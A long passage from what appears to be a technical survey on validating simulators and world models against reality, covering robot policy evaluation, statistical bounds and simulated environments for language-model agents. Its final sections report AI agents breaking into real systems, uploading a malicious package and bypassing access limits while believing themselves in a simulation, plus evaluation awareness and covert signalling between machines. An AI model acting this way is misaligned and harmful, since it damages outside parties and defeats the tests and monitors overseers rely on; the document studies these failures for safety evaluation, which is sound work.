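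Cornish and colleagues show that this limit is general. If the people or programs in the log sometimes chose actions other than a given sequence, the log does not determine what would have happened if they had all followed it. Without further assumptions, even an infinitely large log cannot confirm that a digital twin is interventionally correct.

Their example is a fleet of cars whose drivers know how old their brake pads are, but the log does not record the pads' age. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes a car with old pads skid, so drivers with old pads avoid it. Suppose 60% of the cars have new pads and brake hard, while the other 40% have old pads and never do. The log then shows hard braking working every time, even though only 60% of the cars would stop if they all braked hard. Judged against the log, a twin that wrongly predicts 100% would therefore seem more accurate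 than one that correctly predicts 60%.

The log can still refute some twins. The 40% of cars that never braked hard might all have stopped or all have skidded, so the true share lies between 60% and 100%. A twin that predicts 50% is wrong whatever the hidden causes are. In general, if a share p of the log followed the actions in question, with average outcome y, then

p·y + (1 − p)·lowest ≤ true average ≤ p·y + (1 − p)·highest

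where "lowest" and "highest" are the limits of the outcome. The econometrician Charles Manski published this kind of bound in 1990. It is wide when few people followed the actions, which is usual for long sequences. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at subgroups whose intermediate measurements made the sequence a common choice.

They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using four-hour records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, grouped into 25 combinations. They used a random 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities. Each hypothesis was that the simulator's average for some subgroup and treatment lay on the permitted side of one of the bounds. They tested the hypotheses on the remaining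 records and 26,115 simulated patients, with a correction that kept the chance of any false rejection at 5%.

The tests refuted the simulator on 10 of the 14 quantities. For chloride in the blood they rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses, and for sodium 21 of 94. The simulator's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose, so the developers know where to look. Manski's original bounds gave far fewer rejections, only 1 of 46 for chloride.

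Comparing the simulator directly with the log would have been misleading in some cases. Cornish and colleagues show two subgroups for bicarbonate, and the simulator is closer to the recorded averages in the subgroup where the bounds refute it. The simulator may be accurate for the four quantities without a rejection, or the bounds may have been too wide to expose an error. The method also assumes that the real process stays the same between testing and deployment.

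### Choosing the actions in the test

The causal objection applies to logs of other people's choices. It does not apply when the tester chooses actions at random, because a coin toss cannot depend on unrecorded factors such as the sound of a lift or the age of a brake pad. Cornish and colleagues accept this, and give randomised controlled trials as the standard example. The objection also does not apply when choices depend only on recorded observations and independent chance. A software agent's logs therefore meet this condition if an engineer records everything the agent observes, though they still contain nothing about the results of actions the agent never took.

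Controlled intervention removes hidden causes, but testers still have to cover many possible sequences of actions. With 25 treatments to choose from each hour, there are 390,625 possible sequences over four hours, more than thirty for every patient in the sepsis study. If the recorded observations capture everything that affects the next step, testers can compare single steps and use the step-by-step bound to cover long runs. A hidden quantity such as brake wear rules this out, because the effect of braking now may depend on braking an hour ago.

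Some interventions are also too dangerous to try. No hospital would assign sepsis treatments at random from all 25 combinations, and the robot should not open the door until there is a barrier across the shaft. Testers therefore have to choose where to intervene, and the exploiting policies of Amigo and colleagues are a sensible guide because they lead to the errors that training would use.

However, each time the engineers repair the model, training produces a different policy, so a test of the previous policy does not cover the new one. The last test has to run the policy they will deploy. For the humanoid robot, that test consisted of ten attempts, eight of which succeeded. This result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the policy succeeds more than 49% of the time.

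## Learned simulators of the physical world against real trials

Ten real attempts leave a policy's success rate very uncertain, but running hundreds for every new version would be slow and expensive. Roboticists have therefore tried to estimate success rates in simulation. In 2024, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced SIMPLER, a set of conventional simulated scenes, and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance in more than 1,500 paired evaluations. Newer studies use learned world models, which generate the camera images the policy would see.

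### Success rates in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a version of the video generator Veo 2 trained further on robot data. The model receives the first images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and the movements the policy commands, then generates the next images, to which the policy reacts. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. Each version faced 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in reality and in the video model. The simulated runs lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether they succeeded. The model ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

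The team then edited the images to add a new background, a small or large distracting toy, or a new object to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. However, this correlation was computed from only four or five points, so a standard 95% interval around it would include zero. The experiments took more than 1,600 real trials in total.

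The team also used the same simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This is good evidence that some simulated failures also happen in reality, but a safety argument would need evidence that every real failure also appears in simulation, which these tests don't provide.

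Several 2026 studies report even higher correlations. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran policies for 30 seconds from the starting images of RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test policies on the same type of robot. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used policies from the same benchmark. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that predicts touch as well as images, and *PlayWorld* (2026) describes one that learned from a robot's autonomous play.

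| Study | Policies | Trials | Pearson correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated, compared with the real leaderboard | 0.989 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 90 real and 90 simulated per policy | 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3, on 4 tasks | 60 scenes per task and policy | 0.885 (average over tasks) |
| *PlayWorld* | varied designs, training data and tasks | 20 real and 50 simulated per policy | 0.877 |

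Some of these tests are less demanding of the simulator than others. Tu and colleagues gave their model the actions that the policy had taken in the real run, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. Those actions also give the model information about the real outcome, because a robot moves differently after dropping something. Jeon and colleagues let the policy react to generated images, but their automatic judge, which scored each run from 0 to 5, gave the policy credit for progress made before the world model failed, for example by making an object vanish. This is fair to the policy, but it leaves many of the simulator's errors out of the score.

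Real trials also leave a policy's success rate uncertain. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy. If a policy succeeds in 12 of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

### What a correlation leaves out

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats the correlation between simulated and real success rates as the central measure of a world model used for evaluation. Suppose four policies have these rates:

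| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 90% |
| D | 70% | 100% |

The correlation is exactly 1, although every simulated rate is 30 points too high. An engineer could use this simulator to pick policy D, but the robot would fail in 30% of real runs when the simulator had predicted no failures.

In Wang and colleagues' terms, a success rate is the probability that one requirement, "the robot completes the task", is met. If the success rates of a simulator and a robot differ by 30 percentage points, the two are c-approximately conformant only for c above 0.3. The correlation does not show this difference. It also does not show whether the traces are close, because calculating it does not involve comparing simulated runs with real ones.

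A low correlation can be just as misleading. If four policies really succeed in 80, 81, 82 and 83% of runs and the simulator gives 83, 82, 81 and 80%, the correlation is −1, but no rate is off by more than 3 points. The result depends heavily on how different the policies are. If their true rates have a standard deviation of s, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation is roughly

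s / √(s² + e²)

With errors of 5 points, the correlation is 0.97 if the policies' rates spread by 20 points, but 0.37 if they spread by 2. A study can therefore raise its correlation by including some very bad policies, without improving its simulator.

Published correlations for the same model vary widely. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between the world model Ctrl-World and the conventional simulator RoboTwin, across five policies chosen to differ in ability. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also used RoboTwin and five policies but reports 0.173. It used different policies and averaged the correlations calculated within each of 20 tasks. Chance does not explain the low figure, because two sets of RoboTwin runs had a correlation of 0.942.

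Errors in the rates themselves are more informative. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, and also the fitted line

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

On this line, a policy that succeeds in 10% of real runs appears to succeed in about 19%, and one that succeeds in 90% appears to succeed in about 84%, so the simulator overrates poor policies and underrates good ones. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look too easy, whereas the Veo simulator made them look too hard, so no single correction would work for all of them.

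*PrimeSim* (2026) reports a much more accurate simulator. It ran eight policies, with success rates from 29% to 85%, from the same 300 starting positions in its world model and in LIBERO. The largest error for any policy was 7.0 points and the average was 2.8, about what one would expect from two independent samples of 300 runs in a single environment. A rival model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the best policy by 18.3 points. LIBERO is also a simulator, so these errors do not include the gap between it and a real robot.

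An average of signed errors can hide large errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on a world model for surgical robots, defines such a mean bias. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which compares a world model with RoboTwin, the bias was 0.4 points, while the average size of the errors was 7.1 points.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that preserving the ranking of policies matters more than matching their success rates. That is reasonable for a laboratory deciding which policy to develop further, but someone deciding whether to let a robot work near people needs to know how often it fails.

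### Failing in the right way

Qin and colleagues objected to comparing probabilities because two robots can fail equally often for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues checked seven world models for this problem. They recorded 5,000 runs in RoboTwin, repeated them in each world model, and had experts label every failure by type and by stage of the task. Reaching for the wrong object, for example, is a planning error, while dropping the right one is an execution error. They also compared RoboTwin with itself to measure how much disagreement chance alone produces.

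| Measure | RoboTwin against itself | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of failure types | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of failure stages | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average error in the frequency of a failure type | 6 points | 16 points |

The model with the best correlation of success rates had a correlation of only 0.05 for failure stages. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. The total failure rates, 88% in RoboTwin and 76% in DreamDojo, differ by only 12 points. But an engineer who relied on DreamDojo would work on the wrong skill. This is again the problem of an incomplete list of requirements. Adding "the robot does not fail at grasping the small block" to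 the list would raise the gap from 12 points to 60.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. In RoboTwin, one policy always succeeded in adjusting a bottle turned by −60 degrees and never succeeded at −80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the extra turn would raise the success rate, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points. Over 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the change in 95% of comparisons. This is partly because the pairs were chosen where RoboTwin's success rate drops steeply, so a model that predicted an equally steep drop, but at −100 degrees, would also seem to understate the change. Either error would make the model a poor guide to where the robot is safe.

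The benchmark includes 400 runs of a real humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The two best world models were off by about 9 points in the frequency of each failure type, not far above the 6-point difference between repeated runs of RoboTwin. No one repeated the real runs to measure how much the robot's results vary by chance. The stage at which a run failed was harder to predict than the type of failure. The model with the highest correlation for failure stages in sweeping, 0.47, had a correlation of only 0.05 for clothes.

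### Cars that turn correctly with the wrong forces

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares measurements taken during a run, which is closer to comparing traces. The manoeuvre was a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the way it is travelling. Failed attempts can roll the car over, so the engineers used a simulator to choose conditions that looked safe and drove the real vehicle only under those conditions. The real and simulated vehicles performed the same rotation, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real peak body lean (roll).

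This simulator would pass a test of whether the car completes the turn. But if the requirement were that the car never lean beyond some angle, the simulator would make the car look much safer than it is.

Other driving studies use another simulator as the standard. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested 83 driving planners with a method that needs less computation, and its scores correlated strongly with those from the nuPlan simulator. Older measures, which compare a planned path with a recorded one and never let the planner act, barely correlated with nuPlan's scores. This shows that the new method can replace nuPlan, but not that either predicts what happens on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, therefore records what each study used as its reference, which can be real for some components and simulated for others.

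### Correcting simulated results with real trials

An engineer who needs a policy's real success rate does not have to trust the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe SureSim, the method of paired trials mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

1. Draw test conditions, such as objects and starting positions, at random from the range of conditions that matters.
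2. Run the policy in simulation in all of them.
3. Choose n of the conditions at random and run the real robot there too.
4. For these n pairs, average the real score minus the simulated score. This is the correction.
5. Add the correction to the average of all the simulated scores.

If Y is the real score and f is the simulated score, the expected result is E[f] + E[Y − f] = E[Y], so the simulator's bias cancels regardless of its size.

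If both the real and simulated docking robots dock in 60 of 100 paired trials, only the simulated one docks in 10, and neither docks in 30, the correction is −10 points. If the simulated robot then docks in 71% of another 10,000 runs, the estimate for the real robot is 61%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 paired differences (real minus simulated), which are −1 in ten trials and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.09. The 95% interval is about 61% ± 6 points. The 100 real trials alone, with a variance of 0.24, would give 60% ± 10 points, and narrowing that to ± 6 would take about 260 real trials.

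These margins use the normal approximation. Badithela and colleagues instead use a betting method that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known bounds. The method is related to the scores used to build confidence sequences.

The study tested two policies on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Runs that got only as far as a grasp received partial scores. Each interval used 60 paired trials. The simulator was a conventional physics engine, but the method would work the same way with a learned one.

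| Policy | Additional simulations | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General policy, mixed starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General policy, easy starting positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

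The correlation here is between trials of a single policy, not between policies. The method saves real trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In the last row, the average score was 0.93 in simulation and 0.98 in reality, a gap of only 5 points. The simulator was still useless for saving real trials because it could not predict which of them would fail. More simulation helps only up to a point, since the 60 differences set a lower limit on the width of the interval.

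The guarantee assumes that the additional simulated conditions come from the same distribution as the paired ones. In these experiments the match was only approximate, because no large collection of objects exists in both real and simulated form. The paired objects were the researchers' own, and the additional ones came from a public library of 3D models. For the general policy with mixed starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real robot scored 0.83. If the library objects are harder to grasp, the drop from 0.83 is an error that the interval does not account for.

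*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related method, control variates, to an autonomous car. It replays the first two seconds of events from real drives, such as intersections and stops, then lets a simulator continue for eight. The simulated results correlated well enough with the real ones to reduce the uncertainty in measures such as how well the car keeps to the centre of its lane. Badithela and colleagues object that the method's confidence interval relies on a variance estimated from the data, and that this estimate can be too small when there are few pairs of real and simulated runs. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, they found signs that such intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs.

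SureSim certifies the policy's average score, not the simulator's accuracy. Its interval would still be valid if a coin toss replaced the simulator, but in the docking example it would widen to about ± 14 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone. A narrow interval is some evidence that the simulator predicts this policy's successes, but a simulator can do so while getting every trace wrong. The correction applies to one policy under one distribution of conditions, so a retrained policy needs new paired trials.

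### Tests in temporal logic

No published study appears to have used STL or a hyperlogic to check a learned simulator against a real robot or vehicle. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Wang and colleagues, had already suggested conformance testing as a further use of HyperPSTL.

Existing work covers parts of the task. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) provides a tool that monitors STL requirements in nine simulation environments, including LIBERO, and measures the margin by which a policy meets them. The paper does not compare these margins with those of a real robot. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) checks the traces of automatically generated simulators against a written specification, not against measured traces. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets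 with Conformance Guarantees* uses measured traces, but it checks models made of equations and bounded disturbances.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) comes closest to measuring a distance between a learned model and a physical robot. It uses conformal prediction to bound the error of a fixed world model on 192 single steps from 15 recordings of a real robot arm. The error is a distance between the predicted and actual image features, computed by a neural network, so it can't be directly compared with a requirement such as "within 5 cm of the dock". The bound also covers only one step at a time, and errors can build up over a run.

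One practical obstacle to testing video models is that STL formulas are written over variables, such as an object's position. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, and a tool such as SPECOLA can read it. A video model produces only images, so an engineer would have to estimate positions from both the generated and the real frames, and errors in those estimates would affect the comparison.

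A rough test needs fewer real trials. An engineer could record when each run completes its task and compare the distributions of real and simulated completion times, as Wang and colleagues did for startup times. Tu and colleagues had 90 real and 90 simulated runs for each policy. With that many, Wang and colleagues' large-sample formula would determine the largest gap between the two distributions to within about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is enough to detect a simulator whose robot finishes far too early.

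## Simulated digital environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents are also trained and tested in simulated environments. In these programs, a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a shop's order system. Because the agent's environment is software, an engineer can copy parts of it exactly, which nobody can do with a warehouse floor. Other users, live data and the rest of the internet are much harder to reproduce.

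### What takes the place of the real environment

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, that runs real software. Its operating system responds as it would anywhere else because it is the same program. The mismatch comes from the files, accounts and history, which are whatever an engineer put there. A copied website can be a working replica with its own database, or a set of saved pages that an agent can read but not order from. A second language model can also simulate the environment by responding to the agent's commands with what the tool, web page or user might have returned. *False Prophets* (2026) describes such models as less reliable than virtual machines but much easier to adapt to new scenarios.

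Two leading AI companies came to rely more on these substitutes in autumn 2026. On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists actions its Claude models had taken on real websites: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on their tool for fetching pages.

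A model in training at OpenAI got online on 20 September through a misconfigured server. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused its top training work for 11 days and now has its most advanced models browse a cached copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) calls this an "offline world", and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxed environments as the safeguard for the research stage.

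A cached web, like the corridor model with the unopened door, conforms to the real system only under some policies. An agent that only reads gets the right pages, though they may be out of date, but one that submits a form gets a realistic response only if someone has built a working form behind the page. Several of the actions that worried Anthropic were more like submitting a form than reading, so testing with saved pages would probably not have revealed them.

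### What a trace contains

For a software agent, a trace is a sequence of messages, tool calls and states. The agent sends messages and tool calls and receives replies. The state is everything in the environment that can affect later replies, such as files, database records and account settings.

The trace has to include the state because replies reveal little of it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes report.txt. The command may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file many steps later should produce an error. A simulator that doesn't record the deletion gives the same replies as the real system until that attempt.

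An engineer also has to decide whether to include the agent's written reasoning in the record. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. A monitoring program flagged about 50% of one model's actions when it did not read the reasoning of that model, Claude Mythos 5, but only about 1% when it did, because the reasoning contained firm assertions that nothing was real. Some events would not appear in a list of messages and tool calls, with or without the reasoning. According to Constantin, when OpenAI set its own agents against its new defences, some passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware.

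### Comparing text, state and requirements

Two texts with no words in common can have the same effect, while changing a single character can make a text's effect very different. For example, `rm *.txt` deletes the text files in a folder, but `rm * .txt`, with one extra space, deletes every ordinary file there.

Suppose an agent in an online shop asks for a refund on order 1182. The real system replies "Refund of €40 issued for order 1182" and records the refund. The table compares four simulators with the real system.

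| Simulated reply | What the simulator records | Difference in text | Difference in state | Customer gets €40 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done. The buyer has their forty euros back" | €40 for order 1182 | every word | none | yes |
| "Refund of €40 issued for order 1183" | €40 for order 1183 | one character | one refund missing, one extra | no |
| "Refund of €40 issued for order 1182" | nothing | none | one refund missing | no |
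| "Two refunds of €20 issued for order 1182" | two refunds of €20 | a few words | one refund missing, two extra | yes |

A distance on text is misleading in the first three rows. It is also useless for transfer, because the theorem of Qin and colleagues assumes that close traces meet a requirement by similar margins, and here a single character determines whether the customer gets the money. With such a distance, real systems would not even conform to themselves, because two runs of the same program print different times and transaction numbers.

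One remedy is to have another language model judge the replies. Long and colleagues use a benchmark in which GPT-5.2 rates each predicted reply from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Such a judge can accept a paraphrase. But requirements aren't stated in terms of these ratings, so an engineer can't turn an average rating of 4 into a bound on lost refunds.

A distance on state can have the right units, such as euros for the difference between the customer's simulated and real balances. The argument from the docking robot then applies. If the simulated balance is at least €40 and the distance is at most €1, the real balance is at least €39. Measuring this distance requires access to the state of both the simulation and the real system. Engineers can compare two sandboxes file by file, but a language model that simulates a shop from a prompt has no order database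 to inspect. Some harmful actions, such as reading customers' private messages, change no record, so the state needs to include a log of who read what.

Comparing requirements is again c-approximate conformance, usually with the single requirement that the agent completes the task. It works for any simulator whose outcomes someone can score. In the table, it accepts both the paraphrase and the split refund, which is probably what the shop wants, unless its accounting requires a single entry per refund.

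### Language models that simulate environments

With plain prompting, a language model receives a description of the environment and the history so far, then writes the environment's next reply. It has to work out the current state from the history every time, so its errors can build up over a long run, as they do in other world models.

Long and colleagues built a system called Trace2Env for cases where only old recordings of an environment remain. It works as follows:

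1. Before any simulation, a language model turns the recordings into a "worldbook". This contains the format of each action, real examples of replies, and rules inferred from several cases, with links to the recordings that support them.
2. When the agent acts, a second model looks up relevant entries. It also consults a record of the current state and a memory of earlier steps.
3. A filter marks each entry as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format. A recording can show how the terminal displays a file, for example, but not that the same file exists now.
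4. The model proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state.
5. A separate program tries the changes on a copy of the state and accepts or rejects them.

The most informative experiment used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent played in the simulator, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real game.

| Simulator | Success in simulation | Success when replayed in the real game |
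|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 97% | 3% |
| Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |

The plain simulator evidently let the agent succeed with actions that the game rejects. An engineer who saw only the left column would choose it over Trace2Env, the better simulator. If the only requirement is completing the task, the plain simulator conforms only for c above 0.94, while Trace2Env conforms for c just above 0.03.

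The simulated runs failed 12% of the time and the replayed ones 15%. If no run failed in both, the simulator and the game would disagree on 27% of runs, even though their failure rates differ by only 3 points. Replaying also prevents the agent from reacting. An agent playing the game itself would see an error message and might try something else, so the right-hand column shows how often the simulated actions work, which may differ from the agent's success rate in the game. ALFWorld is also far simpler than a company's computer system.

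*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests a language model as a simulator of environments for training agents. The model simulated about 4,000 environments that were not part of its own training, all for the agent framework OpenClaw. Agents trained in them gained 4.3 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. In web search, training in simulation gave better results than training with a live search engine. The gains shrank when the simulator started without a detailed description of the initial state.

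These results concern usefulness, and the same study contains good evidence that a simulator can be useful without matching the real web. Agents trained in wholly invented worlds, whose facts were consistent but false, also improved at real search tasks. An agent can learn to check sources or refine a query even when the pages it trains on match nothing on the real web. A benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence that the simulator would give the right answer in a safety test.

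*EnvSimBench* (2026) measures fidelity directly, by checking whether language models reproduce the specified behaviour of executable environments. It attributes their failures to the models generating plausible text where programs follow exact rules. It also warns that agents trained on wrong replies learn from wrong rewards. Its results apply to environments with explicit, executable rules. Simulating a customer, or a website whose code is unavailable, would need separate validation.

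### A classifier as a conformance test

There is a way to compare transcripts without choosing a distance. Give a classifier an equal number of simulated and real transcripts and ask which are which. Let S and R be the two distributions, and let A be the set of transcripts that it labels "simulated". Its accuracy is

a = ½ S(A) + ½ (1 − R(A))

which rearranges to S(A) − R(A) = 2a − 1. No such difference can exceed the total variation distance, so

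total variation ≥ 2a − 1

An accuracy of 80% implies a distance of at least 0.6, so at most 40% of the simulated runs can be paired with identical real ones, however one pairs them.

The classifier's accuracy must be measured on transcripts that were not used to train or choose it. Suppose it labels 160 of 200 new transcripts correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent results, its true accuracy is at least 71% with 95% confidence, which proves only that the distance is at least 0.43. With 1,600 correct out of 2,000, this lower bound rises to 0.54.

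This test can refute conformance but never establish it, because an accuracy of 50% may just mean that the classifier is poor. A high accuracy can come from a trivial difference. If every simulated machine is named "sandbox-01" and no real one is, the distance is 1, even though the simulated and real machines may handle every command the same way.

A warehouse's name does not affect how a robot's wheels move, but a language-model agent reads the name, and its behaviour may depend on it. Suppose an agent correctly identifies simulated and real runs with accuracy a = 80% in each case, and does harm exactly when it takes a run to be real. It then does harm in 20% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones, a gap of 2a − 1, or 60 percentage points.

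### How well models recognise evaluations

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, which included chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five closed questions about each transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

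They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

AUROC is not accuracy, so the formula 2a − 1 does not apply to it, but a similar bound does. For any cut-off on the score, let h be the share of evaluations above it and f the share of real transcripts above it. The difference h − f can't exceed the total variation distance t. AUROC is the area under the graph of h against f, and this graph stays below both the line h = f + t and the line h = 1. The area below both lines is 1 − (1 − t)²/2, which gives

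t ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

Ignoring sampling error, the weakest models' results therefore imply a distance of at least 0.31, and Claude Opus 4.6's results imply at least 0.53. On an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues build on, the AUROC was up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools, which implies a distance of at least 0.68.

These distances are between evaluations and ordinary use, which differ in much more than the environment. Many of the evaluation transcripts are short exam-style questions, which few users ask. A model can recognise such an evaluation from the question alone, even if all the tools are real.

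Realism scores also depend on which model is the agent in the transcript. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions from six models, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. The agent's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A classifier could therefore appear to detect a simulation when it has only detected that a different model did the work.

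A test of the environment would need the same agent and the same tasks in the simulated and real environments, as the conformance formula for the docking robot requires the same commands. The transcripts should also end where the agent has to decide, since a judge that reads further may use clues the agent had not yet seen. The real environment's transcripts would have to come from live runs, which Anthropic has stopped doing in its internal evaluations. Logs of customers' sessions are the obvious replacement, but their tasks would again differ from the simulated ones.

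Besides asking a model, researchers can measure recognition with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it processes a text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes could separate tests from real use, although nobody had trained the model to make the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in six models of different sizes and designs. The separation was present before the models were trained to follow instructions and became much clearer during the first stage of that training.

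A model's written remarks about being tested are a less reliable measure. Li and colleagues recount that Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that models that do not reason in writing make them less than 1% of the time. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognise a test.

### Whether behaviour changes

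Volkswagen's software needed a way to recognise the official test and a rule for driving differently outside it. Evaluation awareness provides only the recognition. To find such a rule, one can change the test slightly and see whether the behaviour changes a lot, as Biewer and colleagues did with the Nissan. Training could produce such a rule in an agent without anyone intending it, which makes the rule harder to find because any detail of the text might be the trigger.

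The best current evidence suggests that agents do more harm in tests than outside them, whereas the car was cleaner in the official test. In the exercises that Anthropic assessed, Claude was told to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine and that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Anthropic later recreated the situation with a simulated internet and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

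In all these harmful runs, the model's reasoning described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the machines as real but the people as bots or actors. A language model does write the human messages in these tests, and Anthropic admits that they can read as if one wrote them.

The incidents show that models can do harm in real environments that they mistake for simulations. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, while still describing its environment as a simulation in its reasoning, and 15 real systems installed the package. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could access was real and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack once it recognised the mistake, but in most reruns from that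 point it continued.

If an agent does harm only when it takes its surroundings to be fake, then

harm rate in reality = (share of real runs it takes to be fake) × (harm rate in those runs)

For example, if the shares are 10% and 40%, the agent would do harm in 4% of real runs. A simulation can help estimate the second share, provided that mistaken and correct beliefs lead to the same actions. It can't supply the first, because that share concerns real environments.

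The formula also assumes that a model's stated belief drives its actions, which is doubtful for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from points in the incident after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse for continuing.

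Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it went on to act against the company's system after various edits.

| Edit to the transcript | Any action against the company | Changes, break-in attempts or scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
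| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

These experiments have the form of a doping test, because they compare runs whose inputs are nearly the same. Deciding which inputs count as nearly the same requires a judgement about what ought to matter. A prohibition should change the behaviour, so the last two rows are what one would hope for. The registration record made almost no difference, which a doping test would count as a pass. But consistency between a test and reality is worth having only if the behaviour in the test is acceptable. The agent was attacking a real company either way, and the Nissan exceeded the legal limit even in the official cycle.

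Editing the text may change more than the model's impression of being tested. Researchers can instead leave the text alone and strengthen or suppress the internal signal that a probe detects. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is more direct evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves.

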